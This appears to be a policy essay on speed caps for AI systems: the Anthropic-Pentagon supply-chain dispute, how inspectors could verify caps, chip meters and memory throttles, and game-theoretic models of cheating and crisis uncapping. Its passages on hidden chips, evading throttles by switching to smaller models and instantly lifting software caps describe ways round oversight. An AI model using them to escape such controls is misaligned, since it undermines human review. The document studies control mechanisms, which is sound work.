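Jamming is a more serious problem for rules that require human approval at the last moment, because a drone without a link cannot receive it. The 2012 US directive addressed this by requiring that semi-autonomous drones that lose contact attack only targets an operator has already selected. Such a drone may be less useful when its target moves out of sight. An army could avoid this limit by letting the drone search for new targets, but the drone might then circle slowly for an hour before choosing one, and nobody could stop it even though it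 stayed within a speed cap the whole time.

### What happened to a supplier that kept a limit

Anthropic lost much of its defence business because it refused to drop its limits on military use. It sought to limit autonomy, not speed, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March, the Pentagon barred the company from its supply chain under two laws (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). In May, eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed agreements to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally under one of the two laws (TechRadar, *'Illegal and baseless'*). But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the ban under the other by two votes to one, because the Pentagon could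 reasonably fear that Anthropic's model, Claude, would refuse a task during an operation (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), but two days later Morse thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The ban does not cover the rest of the federal government.

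A supplier that built a speed cap into its models might provoke a similar response. The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, allowing exceptions of at most a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets the rule on ending contracts as referring to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

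The government could still order a speed cap for its own systems. The memorandum requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. Operators cannot do that if the system finishes before they understand what it is doing. Except against threats as fast as an incoming missile, a speed limit may be the simplest way for the department to meet its own requirement.

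## Whether a shared cap could be checked and would hold

The US government can inspect its own military systems to see whether they keep to a speed limit, but it can't inspect China's. If two countries or two companies agreed on a cap, each would want evidence that the other was keeping it, and each would need a reason to keep it even when cheating looked advantageous.

### What an inspector would have to see

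The evidence an inspector needs depends on which quantity the cap limits.

| Cap on | What an inspector has to observe | Where to observe it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | The time at which each copy produced each token, including its private reasoning | The software and chips that run the model | Total output does not reveal the speed of each copy |
| Action rate | The time and origin of every order, command or message | Whoever receives them, such as a supplier or bank | Recipients must know which actions come from the same owner |
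| Compute rate | The number of chips and how hard they are working | Data centres and their power supply | A small group of chips is hard to find |
| Mandatory delay | The time of the decision and the time of the act | The recipient, or a record that nobody can alter | The delay may pass without anyone reviewing the decision |

Thinking speed is the hardest of these to check from outside. A data centre that produces 10,000 tokens per second could be running 3,000 copies at the pace of speech or 140 copies at 71 tokens per second, and it might use about the same amount of electricity either way. An inspector would need timings for individual copies, which would require access to software that also handles customers' private data.

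In commerce, a supplier can check an AI buyer's action rate without looking inside the model, by counting its orders. If the cap is ten orders an hour, the supplier can refuse the eleventh. This works as long as each buyer registers under only one identity.

A supplier could also check a mandatory delay, such as half an hour. At nine o'clock the wholesaler's agent sends a cryptographic fingerprint of its order, a short code that hides the contents but won't match if anyone changes them. The agent sends the order itself at half past nine, and the supplier confirms that it matches the code and that the half hour has passed.

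These methods work because the recipient wants to cooperate. But the recipient of a cyber attack is its victim, who may not notice it for months, and an army is unlikely to show a rival its record of commands.

Most research on checking AI agreements concerns large training runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed need years of research before they can be used, although inspectors with physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. They consider running models difficult to monitor because inspectors have to know about every copy. Their most promising answer is to keep a model's parameters inside a secure data centre and watch that building closely. This could work for a company's secret model, but not for an open-weight model that thousands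 of people have already downloaded.

### Meters, licences and throttles inside chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The last column of the table below applies some of them to a speed cap.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What it could do for a speed cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Currently deployable | Show how many chips a customer rents |
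| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection | Give a building's approximate compute rate |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Count chips and examine records |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Show who should have which chips |
| Meters inside chips | Requires research and development | Measure the compute rate directly |
| Licences that expire | Requires research and development | Slow or stop a violator's chips |

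The tools an international agreement needs most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so a cap that relied on them could not take effect for five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful about a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip and controls what the chip can do. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to chips already in use.

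A metered licence gives a chip an allowance of calculations that it uses up as it works. Ansari describes one design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. If nobody renews the allowance, the blocks stop the parts of the chip that they control.

An allowance limits the amount of work more easily than its speed. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Suppose its licence allows 3.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations an hour, which averages 1% of its full speed. The chip could still use the whole allowance in 36 seconds and sit idle for the rest of the hour. To prevent such bursts, the licence would have to ration calculations second by second.

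Another licensing scheme would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when the licence expired. By the earlier calculation for a 100-billion-parameter model, 1% of an H100's computing speed would in principle still allow 50 tokens per second, about 15 times the pace of speech.

A throttle that slows the chip's memory comes closer to a cap on thinking speed. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a Princeton study published in July, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated four such throttles on Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip. A language model first reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer token by token, and the two phases depend on different parts of the memory. The table shows how much performance fell at the strongest setting tested, which cut a resource to an eighth or made a delay eight times as long.

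| Throttle | Loss when reading | Loss when writing |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache (a fast memory that the whole chip shares) | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay in reaching the cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer responses from the cache | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to the memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

An inspector could therefore let a model read quickly but make it write slowly, which would suit a defender with a long log to read. Each throttle adds at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements to a chip, a negligible number. The throttles took up to about 80,000 clock cycles to have their full effect. The study gives this as roughly 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock rate it is about 57 microseconds. Six other kinds of program, such as scientific simulations, generally slowed down far less than the language model.

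An 80% loss of speed would slow a model from 71 tokens per second to 14, which is still four times the pace of speech. Some pairs of throttles slowed the simulated model more than their separate effects would suggest, so deeper cuts may be possible. The owner could also switch to a smaller model. Ma and Forzani welcome this because they want to make a dangerous system less capable, but it would weaken a speed cap, since the smaller model could run as fast as before.

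Nobody has built these throttles yet. Their design assumes that no one can alter the chip, which is more plausible if the threat is an AI agent than if it is a government with its own laboratories. Ansari argues that treaties should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can keep out a determined state for ever. Nobody has worked out in detail how several governments could share control over slowing chips remotely.

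### Chips that inspectors do not know about

Throttles and meters help only if inspectors know where the chips are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. They concluded that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impractical as violations need less computing power. By their count, only two of the proposals include hardware limits on the rate or precision of calculations.

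Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centres located only 15% of the total. That survey relied on public sources, and governments could learn more.

Even a very good search may not be enough to verify a speed cap. The 16 H100s in the earlier example could run over a hundred fast agents while drawing about 16 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. Inspectors could perhaps verify that a country's large data centres were running slowly, but they could not rule out a hundred fast agents elsewhere.

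Breaches of a shared speed cap may be easier to detect in some contests than in others. A hundred fast agents could win every surplus sale in the pump trade, but suppliers would see orders arriving faster than the cap allowed. The same agents might get through a rival's network defences without anyone learning who owned them.

### When discovery comes late

The two-party game so far covered a single decision, but rivals usually meet again, so a party that cheats may lose the other's cooperation later. In this example, the prisoner's dilemma has *g* = *l* = 10 and *h* = 3, and each round lasts a month. Each party values a payoff next month at 90% of the same payoff now, because it is impatient or because the contest might end. Both keep the cap until one discovers that the other has broken it, after which both run uncapped.

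A cheat gets 7 a month until discovery and −6 a month afterwards, instead of 0 for keeping the cap. If discovery takes *T* months, cheating is worth

70 × (1 − 0.9ᵀ) − 60 × 0.9ᵀ = 70 − 130 × 0.9ᵀ.

| Months until discovery | Value of cheating | Does the cap hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −47.0 | Yes |
| 3 | −24.8 | Yes |
| 5 | −6.8 | Yes |
| 6 | +0.9 | No |
| 12 | +33.3 | No |

The cap holds if discovery takes five months but not if it takes six. For comparison, half of the spies in Mandiant's data went unnoticed for about four months or longer.

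The limit depends heavily on how patient the parties are. These parties value next month's payoff at 90% of its full value, so a payoff a year away is worth only 28% to them. At 99%, they would keep the cap even if discovery took five years. The limit also falls as the loss from slower work grows. If each party loses 2 a month, the cap holds when discovery takes three months but not when it takes four.

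Inspections can deter cheating without catching every case. In this example, monthly inspections deter it if each has at least a 13% chance of finding it, and quarterly inspections do if each has at least a 43% chance. Inspections every six months would not deter cheating even if they always found it.

Inspectors can also accuse an honest party by mistake, so a rule that permanently ends the cap after one accusation could end it when no one has cheated. A temporary suspension can also deter cheating, and it can be shorter if cheating is discovered sooner. Suspending the cap for two months is enough if discovery takes one month, but the suspension has to last six months if discovery takes three.

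Fear of a rival's later response won't deter cheating if a single win decides the contest. Suppose one month as the only fast party gives the cheat a permanent lead that earns it 7 a month, worth 70 today. Without that lasting lead, being discovered after one month would have left it with −47. Even a 10% chance of a prize worth more than 470 would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. A government that destroys a rival's forces during a month of cheating may never face a penalty, whereas a wholesaler that cheats for a month gains some cheap pumps and risks years of trade with everyone else.

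### Two models of slowing development

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the same problem for the development of new AI systems. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms can develop. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own system improves and less as its rival's does. The firms "pace" if they stay level with safety research and "race" if they develop at full speed.

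With the values from one of their examples, and a disaster rate that stays constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on that rate. Below 0.5, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, because either firm would gain by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may end up pacing or racing, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, a leading firm would rather slow down for a while than race, even if its rival never slows down.

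In the middle range, a leader that slows down alone may lose little. Fudenberg and Koh describe a leader that keeps pace with safety until its racing rival catches up, then races too. This leader earns only 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. It still prefers to race, though both firms would be better off if both kept pace with safety.

They then let each firm hide its progress until it releases a new system. A firm can build a lead before its rival notices, and keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing. The table gives the longest period of secrecy under which pacing can last, calculated from their formula with the same values. Time in the model has no fixed unit, so only the comparison between rows matters.

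| Disaster rate | Longest period of secrecy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Raising the disaster rate from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the tolerable period of secrecy about seven times as long. Firms can also shorten the period of secrecy, for example by letting outside evaluators report on unreleased systems. However, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how short that period is, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

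Secrecy matters for speed caps as it does for slowdowns in development, since a cheat gains more the longer nobody notices. But the lead gained by breaking a speed cap is less lasting. A firm that secretly develops a better model still has it after discovery, while a firm that secretly runs its models faster keeps only what it has already won once its rival speeds up too. For repeated everyday contests, a speed cap should therefore be easier to sustain than a slowdown in development. A speed cap doesn't share the benefit of waiting for safety research, because it gives people time to review each decision, and they need that time again for the next one.

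*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause development and pay for monitoring. In the main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, mutual racing 1.0 and a successful secret advance 3.2. If the other country discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme, and both end up with 1.0. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or just under 2.5. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so this level of monitoring gives the other country little protection if that success would be catastrophic for it.

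Monitoring becomes more expensive during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. A secret programme could catch up with the leader in 12 months at the start of the pause, but in only 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors therefore have to find it sooner, which raises each country's monitoring cost from about 0.86 to 1.8, while cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never start.

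Gan stresses that these numbers are illustrative, but a speed cap would probably weaken over time for a similar reason. As chips improve, full speed gets further ahead of human pace, and breaking the cap becomes more tempting. If *g* doubles from 10 to 20 in the repeated game, the longest detection lag at which the cap holds falls from five months to two. An agreement would have to improve its inspections every few years to stay equally strong.

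Inspections also need a limit to enforce. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories and finds that such an accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. The accord's auditors could also check running speeds if the companies agreed on a limit and on the consequences for breaking it.

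### Lifting the cap in a crisis

If a cap exists only in software, its owner can lift it in moments by changing a setting. This helps deter secret cheating, because the other side can respond as soon as it finds out. But in a crisis, each side may lift its cap for fear that the other is about to.

In the earlier assurance game (*g* = 2, *l* = 10, *h* = 3), a party keeps its cap only while it thinks the chance that its rival will uncap is below 12.5%. Suppose a false report raises one government's estimate to 15%. That government now expects to do better by uncapping, and a rival that sees the report and expects this reaction should uncap as well, although neither government wanted to.

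Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many proposals for restraining an AI race have antecedents in nuclear arms control. The United States and Russia keep some of their missiles ready to launch within minutes, so that an attack cannot destroy them on the ground. A false warning could therefore lead to a launch before anyone corrects it. In 1997 Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel proposed taking missiles off high alert, for example by storing the warheads separately, so that leaders would have hours or days to find out what was happening.

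Critics answer that a crisis would start a race to put the missiles back on alert. Each side might see the other's preparations as the beginning of an attack, and whichever finished first could strike before the other was ready. The 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review gave this as a reason not to lower alert levels. Supporters reply that submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so finishing first would not win the war.

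The same objection applies to a speed cap, but putting warheads back on missiles takes time and may be visible from outside, whereas changing software settings is instant and leaves nothing to see. A hardware limit, such as chips that can only run slowly, would make uncapping more like re-alerting. In the three cases below, a rival notices the first move after two days and immediately starts to uncap its own systems.

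| | Software cap | Hardware cap, 10 days for each side to reverse | Hardware cap, 3 days for the first side and 10 for its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First side runs fast after | 0 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| Warning before it runs fast | None | 8 days | 1 day |
| Time as the only fast side | 2 days | 2 days | 9 days |

If both sides need the same time to reverse their limits, the side that starts first leads for as long as its rival takes to notice, whether the cap is in software or hardware. Slow hardware does not shorten this lead, but it gives both governments eight days to talk before either runs its AI fast. If one side can reverse its limits sooner, it gains a much longer lead, the situation critics of lower alert levels feared. An agreement would have to match the two reversal times closely, and inspectors would have to check for spare uncapped chips.

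### Starting without a treaty

Rivals can sometimes reduce their weapons without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships, and take its bombers and 450 older missiles off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to respond. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps, including taking about 500 missiles off alert. The two countries did not agree to any inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised. Even so, thousands of weapons were taken out of service within a few years, probably much faster than they would have been under a treaty.

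The two countries gave up little by taking these steps. The United States already planned to scrap the 450 missiles under a treaty signed that July, and both governments wanted the Soviet Union's scattered weapons under secure guard before the country broke up. Each side also kept enough missiles on alert to retaliate. In the game's terms, *l* was small, so the first side to move risked little if the other did nothing.

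A government could begin a speed cap in the same way, by slowing the AI systems where it has least to lose, such as those that recommend counterattacks, and inviting its rival to follow. It could also share information before proposing limits. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are, partly to build the trust that an inspection system would need.

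The two sides would have to exempt time-critical defence to extend the cap to systems whose speed matters more. If exempting missile interceptors and other fast systems that follow fixed rules lowers *l* from 10 to 5 in the assurance game, a government keeps its cap until it thinks its rival is 33% likely to uncap, instead of 12.5%. If *l* falls below 3, the government does better by keeping its cap even when it is certain that its rival has uncapped.

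Inspectors would need to tell an exempt rule from a fast general system. The rule could, for example, run on a small, separate computer that cannot run a language model, much as a Phalanx gun has its own fire-control computer. An inspector could then check the computer's capacity without learning what would make the gun fire.

Detection also has to be much faster in a crisis. In the repeated game, an inspector who visits every three months can prevent cheating, but a crisis may be over in a week. The two sides would need either permanent inspectors at the main data centres or sealed monitoring equipment that reports every hour. They would also need a direct line so that a government could explain a false alarm before its rival lifted its own cap.
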